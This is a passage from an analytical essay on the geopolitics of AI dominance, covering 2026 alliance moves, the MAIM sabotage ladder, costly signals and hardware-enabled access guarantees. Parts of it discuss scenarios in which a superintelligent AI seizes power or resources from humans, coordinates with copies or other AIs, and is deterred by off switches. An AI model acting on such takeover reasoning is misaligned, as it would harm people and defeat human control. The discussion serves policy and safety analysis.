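His other example is the horse. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the late 1910s to about 3 million by 1960, even though cars did not abolish comparative advantage. Many of the animals were worth less than the hay they ate. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post that develops his argument, adds that Ricardo's model assumes that each side owns itself and can refuse to trade. Neither was true of horses, and someone who can force others to work, or take what they have, doesn't need to pay them.

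Defenders of human labour answer that engines could replace nearly everything horses did, whereas people can learn new jobs and use new tools. One reader of *AGI will not make labor worthless* argued that if AI could replace people completely using fewer resources, it would make sense to use the resources that keep people alive for more AI instead, but another called complete replacement "a very big if". It is a big if today, but an AI system that could defeat every government could probably also repair its own servers, so trade may stop protecting people around the time they need it most.

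Yudkowsky's numbers can also support a more hopeful conclusion. If a superintelligence could spare the earth by giving up less than a billionth of its income, it would only have to care about people very slightly to do so. A reader made this objection to his post, and it is better than the one about comparative advantage. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that cared about people could easily spare them, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to build one. So the question again depends on the leader's aims, the second test, which arguments about trade can't settle.

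### What people could threaten

People can influence the losses involved in taking resources more than any other part of the calculation. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, people and an AI each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of everything. Each can expect 40 percent of the original total from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 percent.

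If the AI instead had a 95 percent chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1 percent, it could expect 94 percent by fighting. It might still prefer peace, but only if people accepted less than 6 percent. People could therefore fare badly in a peace even when the AI has a reason to avoid war.

Salib and Goldstein suggest two ways to keep an AI's expected losses from war high: an off switch that need not work every time, or a system that would cripple the world's production of advanced chips if an AI seized power. The second resembles the Soviet Union's automatic nuclear launch system. Crippling production would hurt an AI far more than people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other kinds of chip. Like a fort, the system would let people resist with few resources, provided that the AI could not disable it or stockpile enough chips beforehand.

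Trade could weaken these defences over time. An AI that earned money could buy better hardware, weapons or political influence, and grow so strong that it would lose almost nothing by going to war. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to invest in weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would punish even harmless violations severely. Fines would work only while courts could still collect them.

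### Who would join a coalition?

States could probably stop an early AI system more easily than they stopped Napoleon, because people own the data centres, the power stations and the chip factories. But they would have to act almost unanimously. If copies of the system ran in ten countries and nine cut the electricity to their data centres, the tenth would have the only remaining copies and all of the AI's help. That would give it a strong reason to hold out. The AI could encourage this by offering medicines, money or protection from a hostile neighbour. Governments that feared each other more than the AI would be tempted to accept, just as many European states preferred a distant Britain to a nearby France.

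Other AI systems might join the coalition. If one AI wanted all the world's computing power for its own goal, a second AI with a different goal would have as much to lose as any government. The second AI might prefer a world of many powers in which it could still trade. AI systems that reliably obeyed their owners could also help, though more as the coalition's weapons than as its members.

An AI can have thousands of copies, and they may all have the same goals. Salib and Goldstein warn that if an AI could easily coordinate with its copies, legal rights might no longer give it a reason to keep the peace. AI systems with different goals might also gain more by dividing people's resources among themselves than by fighting over them. A winning AI could offer other AIs a share of what it gains, as sea powers did with their allies.

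Even an AI that sincerely opposed the leader would be a risky partner for people. The fight might leave it with more computing power and no rival to check it. The Nizam of Hyderabad joined the East India Company against Mysore, and by 1800 his own state depended on the Company for its defence.

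## Are other countries uniting against the AI leader?

If governments see AI dominance as their predecessors saw sea power, we should expect most to side with the leader. We should also expect some to hedge by cooperating with the leader while building the means to do without it or resist it. If they see it as Europe saw Napoleon's armies, we should expect other great powers to ally against the leader, arm themselves, or strike before its lead becomes too large. In 2025 and 2026 the leader was the United States, whose companies made the most capable models and whose government could decide who bought them.

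Some actions fit both predictions. A country that builds a national data centre could be hedging or starting a build-up, and Blagden's complaint that build-ups go uncounted applies to AI as much as to warships. Alliances and attacks are easier to interpret because they usually have an obvious target.

### America's allies

Europe and Canada began hedging before the shutdown of June 2026. In the first week of that month, the European Commission published a plan to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology, and Canada presented an AI sovereignty plan a day later, according to PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). The American order came on 12 June, so it did not cause these plans, though it may have made them more popular.

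Three days after the order, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Evian in France. Six of the seven countries had just lost access to Fable 5, which gave them a shared grievance and a chance to act on it together, but they asked for an exemption. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported that delegates raised the idea at the opening dinner with Lutnick, the official who had issued the order. A limited number of "trusted partners", either countries or companies, could use American frontier models. No European bank had Mythos at the time, so the Europeans were partly asking for a defensive tool they had never had.

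In public, the leaders argued as customers of American AI. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said nobody would buy it if it might be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, *Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic's Mythos*). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, wanted all countries to have access to the technology. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) quotes a source who argued that sharing among trusted partners would help keep China from catching up. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, attended as a guest and asked that all democratic countries have access (Prime Minister of India, 2026).

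The governments at Evian wanted their subscriptions restored, much as the neutral states of 1780 wanted their cargoes let through. This fits the sea-power prediction quite well. The request achieved little, though. Macron expected progress within weeks, but Reiners wrote in October that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the summit.

On 25 June, with the order still in force, the EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership, without a guarantee of access to chips or models. France had objected, Reiners reports, until the EU got informal assurances on export controls, which matter most for ASML's chipmaking machines. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty". The EU therefore hedged, joining the leader's partnership while keeping control of ASML's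 machines, the product with which it could hurt the leader most. Washington was doing something similar. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners only in some cases.

In October 2026 Canada and the EU launched an Alliance for the Future, which sounds more like a coalition against the AI leader than anything else American allies have done. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) lists AI with energy, vaccines and payment systems among the things a sovereign country needs secure access to. Canada and the EU plan to work together on cloud services, computing power and AI models. Canada has also joined the European programme that shares supercomputers, and it hopes to become the EU's first associate member.

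Most of the digital alliance between Canada and the European Union is still a plan. Scott (2026), in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*, counts only three technology measures past the proposal stage: talks on digital trade, an agreement between competition authorities, and the supercomputers. In their joint statement, Canada and the European Union (2026) regret American sanctions on the International Criminal Court, so Scott isn't quite right that neither side mentioned the United States explicitly. But they explain the partnership by general "geopolitical tensions" and "economic fragmentation", and the statement's passages on defence are mostly about Russia and the security of eastern Europe.

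The United States, the AI leader, is Canada's only large neighbour, whereas Japan has China nearby and Poland has Russia. Canada also sells most of its exports to the United States, whose president spent much of 2025 talking about making Canada the 51st state. Canada therefore has reason to look for other partners, but tariffs and talk of annexation explain its turn to Europe at least as well as AI does.

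A newer agreement about AI supports the leader. In November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of Pax Silica, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They agreed to treat the security of AI supply chains as a shared responsibility, from chip designs and chipmaking machines to power stations and ports. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission planned to sign soon afterwards, although some EU members worried that the broad wording could restrict their own technology policies.

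The State Department has proposed five working groups, but the declaration contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China. Signing therefore required little of countries, and it also brought them little benefit. The day after the State Department announced the signatures, American officials filed the rule that required new chip licences for Singapore, according to dates given by Morrison Foerster.

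Even so, governments have organized around the AI leader and against its main rival, the pattern Levy and Thompson found for leading sea powers. India's signature on the AI supply chain declaration is the strongest evidence, because India has no defence treaty with the United States and belongs to BRICS, a group of large developing economies that includes China and Russia. But Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a border clash in 2020, and India has had no such clash with the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) puts the agreement in the context of competition with China.

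### National AI programmes

Many governments now pay for their own data centres and models, which they call sovereign AI. The EU, for example, plans very large computing centres called gigafactories. Chang (2026) reports in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* that Stanford researchers found that the products American companies sell for this purpose often keep buyers dependent on American technology. Buyers get more control over where the computers are and whose law applies to them, but not over the chips and software. JUPITER, the European supercomputer that Canadians will now be able to use, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

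*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares national AI programmes to air power. A country that buys fighter jets but can't design or build them will always rely on a foreign partner. This is true, but that country is still better off than one that has to ask an ally to send jets. Chips in a national data centre keep working after a cut-off, and they can run a stored open-weight model. The owner would lose access to spare parts and the next generation of chips, so its position would worsen over a few years, while customers who only rented a model would lose it in an evening. National programmes therefore make governments less exposed to a sudden order like the one in June, but more dependent on American suppliers in the long run.

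Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve some real choice. The most ambitious form of cooperation would be a jointly owned frontier model. It would probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the partners would have to buy most of the chips from American companies, whose exports the US government could block. The partners could threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory chips in return, but that would put them in open economic conflict with a country that also defends most of them.

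The US government objects to this hedging. Reiners reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, dismissed European hopes for technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive without discussing why Europeans want it. Ignoring this question is a mistake if he wants them to stop, because a promise of continued access to American technology would remove one of their best reasons for spending money on their own.

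### China

China is the clearest case of a great power building up its own industry to counter the AI leader. In 2024 it set up a third state fund for its chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In 2025, when the United States allowed Nvidia to resume selling a weakened AI chip to China, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. They accepted less computing power that year so that Chinese chipmakers would have more customers, which suggests they did not see the United States as just another supplier.

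China has also shown that it can retaliate without allies. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking. Three weeks later President Trump met Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Because China can win such a concession quickly by itself, it needs a coalition less than Prussia did.

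China's open-weight models weaken American leverage even in countries that have no agreement with Beijing. Chinese developers have commercial reasons to publish their models, since foreign customers may not trust a service run from China. But any country can then use the models to resist American pressure, much as it could use coastal guns to resist a navy.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict companies that want to install certain models abroad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and technology that is already public would be exempt. China is therefore building a chokepoint of its own, but has so far kept available the models that make it useful to other countries. If Beijing later used the rules to withhold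 its best open-weight models, American leverage would grow again.

Chinese officials object to the American-led groups more than to American AI. The foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and warning against closed, exclusive circles. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published in Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, makes the same argument. In July 2025 China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the BRICS governments had called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance. These are the closest things to a rival bloc, but they offer other countries a voice and cheaper technology without committing anyone to resist the United States.

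No great powers appear to have formed a coalition against the United States over AI. Russia has a motive to form one with China but has little advanced AI to contribute. The two could have a secret agreement, but it would do little to deter the United States.

### Balancing by sabotage

A rival might also check the AI leader without allies, by breaking its equipment. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will do this to any rival that aggressively seeks dominance through AI. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each side refrains from a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return.

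They argue that a state that built a superintelligence could either use it to impose its will on its rivals or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either way, its rivals would fear for their survival and have reason to act before the project was finished. They would also have the means, because a large AI project is easy to damage. Data centres above ground can't be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. A state that understood this would not make the attempt, because it would expect to fail.

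Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly drastic measures:

1. spying on the developer's messages, devices and buildings
2. covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI

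They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They model the second step on Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. They also point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

Under MAIM, as under the land-power view, rivals act against the leader, but they don't have to form a coalition to do it. Napoleon's enemies needed each other because no single army could reliably beat his, whereas a single rival with good hackers might be able to ruin a training run. If this is right, the lack of a coalition is weak evidence of how frightened other states are, because those that can sabotage the leader don't need allies.

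The theory has serious problems, beginning with the question of when to attack. Suppose q is the chance that the leader's project would bring it dominance, L is what the rival would lose in that case, s is the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and C is the cost of the sabotage, including retaliation. The rival should attack only if

s × q × L > C

If L is 100, C is 10 and s is 50 percent, q has to be above 20 percent. AI improves gradually, and outsiders can't tell when a project passes that point, so the rival might attack a harmless project or wait until the leader has finished. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that setting thresholds, watching rival projects and verifying promises are hard, open-ended problems. They suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a data centre was breaking the rules.

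Sabotage may also achieve too little. Stuxnet slowed Iran's nuclear programme but didn't end it. AI developers save copies of a model during training, so they can often restart from the last good copy, and they can spread their work over many data centres. If sabotage delayed the leader by only a few months, s might be 10 percent. In the numerical example, q would then have to be above 100 percent, so an attack would never be worthwhile.

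The loss could also be far greater than 10. An attack on a data centre in Virginia would be an attack on a nuclear power, and the American president might not accept that it was a limited measure to keep the balance. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree on the escalation ladder in advance so that nobody misreads an attack. That would help, but rivals that trusted each other enough to agree on this might also be able to agree to limit the AI projects themselves.

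Another objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that the leader can use sabotage too, and would probably be better at it. Nuclear deterrence works because both sides can do unbearable damage, whatever their relative size. If the leader had the best models for finding and fixing software flaws, its data centres would be harder to break into and its rivals' would be easy targets. MAIM would then protect the leader's dominance instead of preventing it. The follower would still have missiles, but it would have to start at the most dangerous level of escalation.

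There is evidence that states use the lower steps. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing secrets about the company's AI chips while working with Chinese companies. But a competitor would steal designs anyway. Iran has attacked data centres with drones, which Clancy and Naugle cite as an example of how states could reduce one another's AI capacity. In their model a state can also target electricity, water, data or skilled workers, so a rival could idle a data centre by cutting its power. The Iranian attacks confirm that data centres are practical targets, though nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop a superintelligence.

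No state is publicly known to have damaged a frontier training run to hold back the AI leader. This is weaker evidence against MAIM than it seems. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training results are hard to predict even without interference, so a developer whose new model disappointed might not suspect an attack.

### How much the record can show

Two years is a short time to look for a coalition. Anyone who judged Britain's reaction to German naval expansion in 1900, two years after Germany passed the first of the laws that built its battle fleet, would have got it wrong. Some British ministers explored an alliance with Germany until 1901, and Britain did not settle its disputes with both France and Russia until 1907.

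The lack of a coalition so far is only weak evidence that governments regard AI dominance as they regarded sea power rather than land power. Suppose the chance of seeing no coalition by the end of 2026 is roughly 95 percent if they see it like sea power and 80 percent if they see it like land power. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely should now put the chance of the sea-power view at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54 percent. If there were still no coalition after ten years and the American lead had become overwhelming, the two chances might be 90 percent and 30 percent, and the same calculation would give 75 percent.

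The figure of 80 percent is high because the American lead is still fairly narrow. Levy and Thompson found that states did not systematically balance even against leading land powers until those powers came close to dominating Europe. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence think the United States and China are moving towards parity in AI and that China could lead in large language models by 2030, according to InternetUA's *Дев'ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026). If governments believe something like this, they have no reason yet to unite against American dominance, whatever they think AI could do to them.

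American allies also fear China more than they fear the United States. Fear of a rival helped the sea powers too, since France frightened Europe into siding with the Dutch and the British. But such fear would protect a leader with a large army just as well. During the Cold War, Western Europe welcomed hundreds of thousands of American soldiers. The signatures in San Francisco are therefore much better evidence about China's neighbours than about AI.

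China is the only great power that is both near the AI frontier and independent of American protection, and it is arming. This is some evidence for the land-power view. It would be stronger evidence if the rivalry had begun with AI, but China was building up its armed forces against the United States long before chatbots became useful.

Other governments may be quiet because they trust the United States or because opposing it would be too risky, and outsiders can't tell which. Qatar depends on American chips and an American air base, so its friendliness is very weak evidence of trust. The EU's friendliness is better evidence because the EU has more leverage, with a huge market and the chip-equipment maker ASML. But most EU members also rely on American troops and nuclear weapons.

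Alliances that countries join out of weakness can end quickly. In 1812 Prussia and Austria, both of which Napoleon had beaten, together sent about 50,000 soldiers to help him invade Russia. Counted by alliances, most of the continent was on his side that June. He lost his army in Russia that winter, and by the following August both countries were at war with him.

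## Can an AI leader convince others that it is no threat?

An AI leader has reason to reassure allies that support it only out of weakness, and even more reason to reassure rivals that might sabotage its data centres. Eyre Crowe, an official at the British Foreign Office, believed Britain had long faced a similar task. In *Perceptions of German Foreign Policy in England*, Crowe (1907) described a maritime state as "the neighbour of every country accessible by sea". He thought a state supreme at sea would naturally inspire "universal jealousy and fear" and tempt the rest of the world to combine against it.

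In Crowe's view, Britain had escaped this because its policy suited most other nations. They wanted above all to stay independent, and Britain opposed any power that threatened to dominate the continent. They also wanted to trade freely, and Britain let them. He wrote that every country would have preferred to rule the sea itself, but if it could not, it would rather Britain did than anyone else.

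Levy and Thompson explained the exemption mostly by what navies can't do. Crowe thought naval strength was frightening in itself, so Britain had to earn its exemption and could lose it. He was hardly a neutral judge of British conduct, but some of the history supports him. The leagues of armed neutrality formed when Britain interfered with neutral trade, and in the early 1780s Britain fought France, Spain and the Dutch Republic at once without a major ally. His point about free trade fits less well, because Britain seldom faced such a coalition even before it repealed the Navigation Acts in 1849.

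If Crowe was right, an AI leader can't earn the exemption just by selling services. It also has to leave other countries independent and keep its markets open, and the United States closed one of its markets for 18 days in June 2026. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the US National Security Strategy as proclaiming that AI "will decide the future of military power". Rivals that believe this have good reason to worry about an American lead.

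Crowe judged Germany by a harsher standard than he did Britain. He concluded that Britain didn't need to decide whether Germany was planning to dominate Europe or only expanding its trade and influence. Peaceful growth could turn into a plan for mastery at any stage, and Germany would end up equally dangerous either way. German assurances might be false, or sincere but impossible to keep. He added that if one state had both the greatest army and the greatest navy, the world would have to combine against it.

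A German official could have said the same about the British navy, which was dangerous whatever Britain intended. An AI leader that wants others to judge it by its conduct therefore has to give them some reason to think that conduct will last.

### Promising before the power arrives

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reassure rivals in the hardest case, in which AI is about to give it a decisive strategic advantage. They want the United States to convince a rival such as China that it would not use that advantage to threaten the rival's survival. Otherwise the rival might start a war to stop the American project.

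The United States would have to promise now what it will do when it is far stronger. Its behaviour while other countries can still resist is weak evidence of how it would behave once they can't. A penalty for breaking that promise could look enormous today but be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made a hundred times larger.

Leaders and their aims also change. In a note at the end of the 1907 memorandum, a colleague of Crowe's worried about this in Germany's case. He compared Emperor William to "a cat in a cupboard" who might jump out anywhere, and thought a different ruler would change the whole situation at once. American presidents change more often than emperors did. Nobody in any government has ever held the kind of power that Patell and Guest have in mind, so even a long record of restraint is limited evidence.

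Suppose the United States promises not to exploit a lead in AI, and that breaking the promise would bring it a benefit of 100 but damage its reputation by 10. An aggressive government would gain 90 by breaking the promise, so it would make the promise, wait until it had the lead, and then attack. A peaceful government would make the same promise, so a rival couldn't tell the two apart and would not be reassured. The promise would bind the aggressive government only if the penalty for breaking it were at least 100.

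In political science, a costly signal is an action expensive enough to be informative. Patell and Guest use Kai Quek's list of four kinds. The table gives an aggressive government's payoff when each signal costs 120.

| Signal | Example | If it attacks | If it refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: pay only for breaking the promise | A solemn public pledge | −20 | 0 |
| Sunk cost: pay now, whatever happens | A large gift | −20 | −120 |
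| Instalment cost: pay later, whatever happens | A gift paid yearly | −20 | −120 |
| Reducible cost: pay now, recover it by behaving well | A deposit | −20 | 0 |

The aggressive government still gains 100 by attacking after it makes the gift. It has even more reason than a peaceful government to make the gift in return for a few quiet years, because it expects to gain more at the end of them. Only the pledge and the deposit change whether it wants to attack.

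A penalty of 120 is hard to find, though. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a country that dominated them might not need their cooperation.

Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over the use of force, so that a president who attacked would also have to defy Congress. Depending on its wording, such a law might not cover a surprise attack by autonomous weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 bill that never passed, for example, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

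### When rivals are unsure

So far we have assumed that the rival knows the lead is coming. Real governments don't know whether AI can produce such a lead, whether the United States will get it, or whether it would use the lead to dominate them.

Suppose domination would cost China 100, and a war that reliably prevented it would cost China 20. China should then fight only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 percent. That chance is

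chance the lead is possible × chance the US gets it × chance the US exploits it

| China's beliefs | Possible | US gets it | US exploits it | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of the worst | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unsure, no promise | 70% | 70% | 50% | 24.5% |
| Unsure, with a promise that costs 10 to break | 70% | 70% | 40% | 19.6% |
| The same promise, after AI has improved | 90% | 90% | 40% | 32.4% |

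The promise still can't restrain an American government that would gain 100 by attacking. But suppose China sees a 10 percent chance that the government would gain only 8, perhaps because it also dislikes ruling foreigners. A penalty of 10 would deter that government, which lowers the chance of exploitation from 50 to 40 percent. That reduction is enough for the previously useless promise to prevent a war. Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance is much more feasible under realistic uncertainty. Rivals may also expect an American lead to be temporary, in which case the promise only has to last until they catch up.

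The last row shows the weakness of relying on rivals' doubt that a decisive lead is possible. That doubt fades as AI improves, so a promise that was strong enough in 2026 may not be strong enough a few years later. A leader would do well to arrange stronger guarantees early.

An AI leader could also let rivals protect themselves. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If better defences reduced China's loss from 100 to 60, China should fight only if the chance of domination was above 33 percent, so even the case in the last row would no longer justify a war. This fits the history of sea power, in which governments with good coastal forts had less need to trust the British.

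Some Americans would object that reassuring an adversary is a concession. Crowe would have sympathized, since he compared Germany to a blackmailer who demanded more each time Britain gave way. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would be protecting itself from a very destructive war, and that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory. But they acknowledge that a rival might exploit the fear of war to extract unreasonable promises.

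### Removing the option to attack

A government doesn't need to promise not to attack if it is unable to do so. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for measures that remove the option of attacking. For example, American AI systems might lack the abilities needed to overpower another country, or they might refuse to use those abilities even if the president asked.

Developers can't yet make a model reliably refuse certain tasks. A rival would also need proof that the United States had no secret AI system without this restriction, which might require tracking most of the country's computing power. Even an AI system that did only harmless research could invent something the armed forces turned into a weapon. Each system would also have to pass the restriction to the next one it helped build. That might require AI whose goals people could not change, which many safety researchers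 consider extremely dangerous.

An AI leader could build restrictions into its weapons instead. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields, weapons that can be used only for defence. A missile that switched itself off in Chinese airspace would only have to detect its location, but one that fired only in response to an attack would have to determine whether an attack had taken place, and either side could try to fool it. Neither would reassure China much if the United States kept many ordinary missiles.

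The United States has given up a technical option before. Chavez (2026) recalls in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that the United States committed in 2007 to building its future GPS satellites without the ability to deliberately degrade the civilian signal. Europe had already launched a test satellite for Galileo by then, so the commitment came too late to persuade Europeans that they didn't need their own system.

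### Guaranteed access for allies

Reiners wants Washington to guarantee Europe's access to American AI, which the EU has already asked for without success. Chavez thinks the United States can't credibly promise never to cut off an ally, so he proposes rules for when and how it may do so:

- It would need a specific reason, such as sanctions evasion, a serious security breach or the theft of a model.
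- It would normally have to give notice, name its legal authority and let the ally fix the problem.
- It would have to try milder steps first, and AI that an ally relies on for essential services such as health care would keep running.
- If the danger came from the model itself, it would have to choose the narrowest restriction that dealt with it.

American officials could have called the Fable jailbreak an emergency, which would have let them move faster under Chavez's rules. But the last of those rules would have made it hard to justify cutting off every foreigner.

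Chavez would begin by writing the rules into deals under the American export programme. The Trump administration has set a partial precedent by promising the United Arab Emirates continued access to American chips as long as it meets security conditions. Officials publicly called that promise "ironclad", which makes it more embarrassing to break and so constrains the government a little.

But a president can quickly cancel a predecessor's promises. President Biden ordered AI developers in 2023 to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Chavez therefore wants Congress to eventually turn the rules into law. After the June order ended, Axios reported that, for now, the Commerce Department can still withdraw access.

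Companies can't provide the missing reassurance. Microsoft has committed to keeping a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if Washington forced the company to stop serving them. This could soften a cut-off but not prevent one, since an American sanctions order overrides any contract. Promises of access also do nothing to reassure China, the country most likely to attack.

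### Access that the supplier can't revoke

Even if a guarantee is sincere, the United States still controls the off switch. In the leverage measure, the guarantee doesn't change the value of the customer's best alternative. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could change that value.

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor that controlled and encrypted everything going in or out. An American developer could then encrypt a model so that it would run only on particular sealed chips, such as those in a French data centre. France would have "irrevocable private black box access": it could use the model without the developer being able to read its questions or switch the model off. The developer would know that France could not copy the model or remove its safeguards, because tampering with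 the case would erase the secret keys.

France would still need new models. A copy from 2026 might be of little use against attackers with a 2028 model, and the United States could refuse to deliver the next model. The arrangement protects a country from a sudden cut-off much better than from slowly falling behind.

Software updates could also bring the off switch back. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the second processor might have to install an update about every three months or block the chip. Regular updates would be a good way to fix security flaws, but whoever approved them could shut down the French data centre by withholding one. For access to be irrevocable, the Americans would have to give up that power or share it with France.

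Governments that remember Crypto AG's rigged machines will also worry about what else the supplier has put inside the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs didn't match. Inspectors could also examine one finished device in every thousand. They would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one altered device if someone had altered 1,000, but only a 0.1 percent chance if someone had altered one. A thief might need only one to steal the developer's model, so the developer would be taking a serious risk too.

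Petrie and colleagues were confident in 2025 that some version could work, but expected early versions to compromise on security. The political obstacle may be larger, because a leader that shares its best models with its rivals gives up much of its lead. Aarne and Petrie call such sharing a balance-of-power guarantee, because it keeps any country from getting too far ahead. They expect leaders to prefer a sovereignty guarantee, under which they would keep their lead but promise not to threaten anyone with it. Countries that are behind would want the balance-of-power guarantee, and would do best to demand it early, while they still had the military and economic strength to bargain.

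The United States has given a kind of sovereignty guarantee before. In 1972 it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that strictly limited missile defences, so that each side could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. It withdrew from the treaty thirty years later, under a different president.

### Sovereignty in a model's specification

Patell and Guest also propose building a sovereignty guarantee into AI systems themselves. A model specification, the document in which a developer describes how a model should behave, could include a rule against helping to violate another country's sovereignty, a principle the United States accepted in the UN Charter. The developer would then train the model to follow the rule. If this worked perfectly, AI systems would refuse a president's order to plan a disarming strike on China. Patell and Guest would add audits, a public procedure for changing the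 rule, and tight limits on who could use versions without it.

Training a model to refuse some wartime orders, and publishing that rule, would not fully reassure rivals. Anyone who holds the model's parameters can cheaply train the rule out again. Chinese officials could read the published specification, but they couldn't see which version of the model the Pentagon was running. After its dispute with Anthropic over military uses, the American government also seems unlikely to accept an AI system that refuses its orders in a war.

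The two governments also disagree about what sovereignty covers. Most people in Washington would see an AI system that helped Taiwan resist an invasion as defending a victim of aggression, while Beijing would see it as interfering in China. The rule might be more useful as a warning than as a barrier, because a government that had to remove it in public would alert its rivals.

### Mutual dependence

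Britain could reassure other countries partly because they could hurt it. Crowe described it as a small island kingdom without a large trained army, dependent on overseas trade for its food. He thought it could not have held out for long if the world had united against it. An AI leader could make itself vulnerable in a similar way, or keep the vulnerabilities it already has.

Leicht's proposal that countries host American data centres in return for access would do this on a modest scale. He thinks countries with another source of leverage, such as an American military base, could get a stable deal without building anything. Patell and Guest go further and suggest that the United States could keep many of its chips in a country over which it had little control. The United States would use the chips remotely, and the host would seize or destroy them if the promise were broken.

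This is a deposit, the reducible cost in the table, and chips suit it better than money. The United States could keep using the chips, so it would never need the deposit back. Their value should also rise as AI becomes more useful, whereas a sum of money might become trivial. Patell and Guest also mention prized historical artefacts, which AI can't make more of. In the worked case, the chips would have to be worth at least 100 to the United States, which might mean a large share of all the chips it owned.

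A powerful leader might take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time, since the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed a war. Choosing a host is a harder problem. Qatar, for example, relies on the United States for protection, so it would be reluctant to destroy American chips on China's behalf. If a country were independent enough to convince China, Washington wouldn't trust it with the chips.

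The United States already depends on Dutch machines, Korean memory and Chinese minerals, so nobody has to negotiate that dependence. But Leicht warns that no supplier's position is permanent, because machines become obsolete and bottlenecks ease. A leader with very good AI should also find substitutes faster than anyone else.

The United States is now trying to end one of these dependencies. Reiners describes Pax Silica as partly an attempt to break China's hold on critical minerals. That is a sensible precaution, since China has used its hold to win concessions. But if the attempt succeeds, China will lose one of its few ways to punish the United States for breaking a promise.
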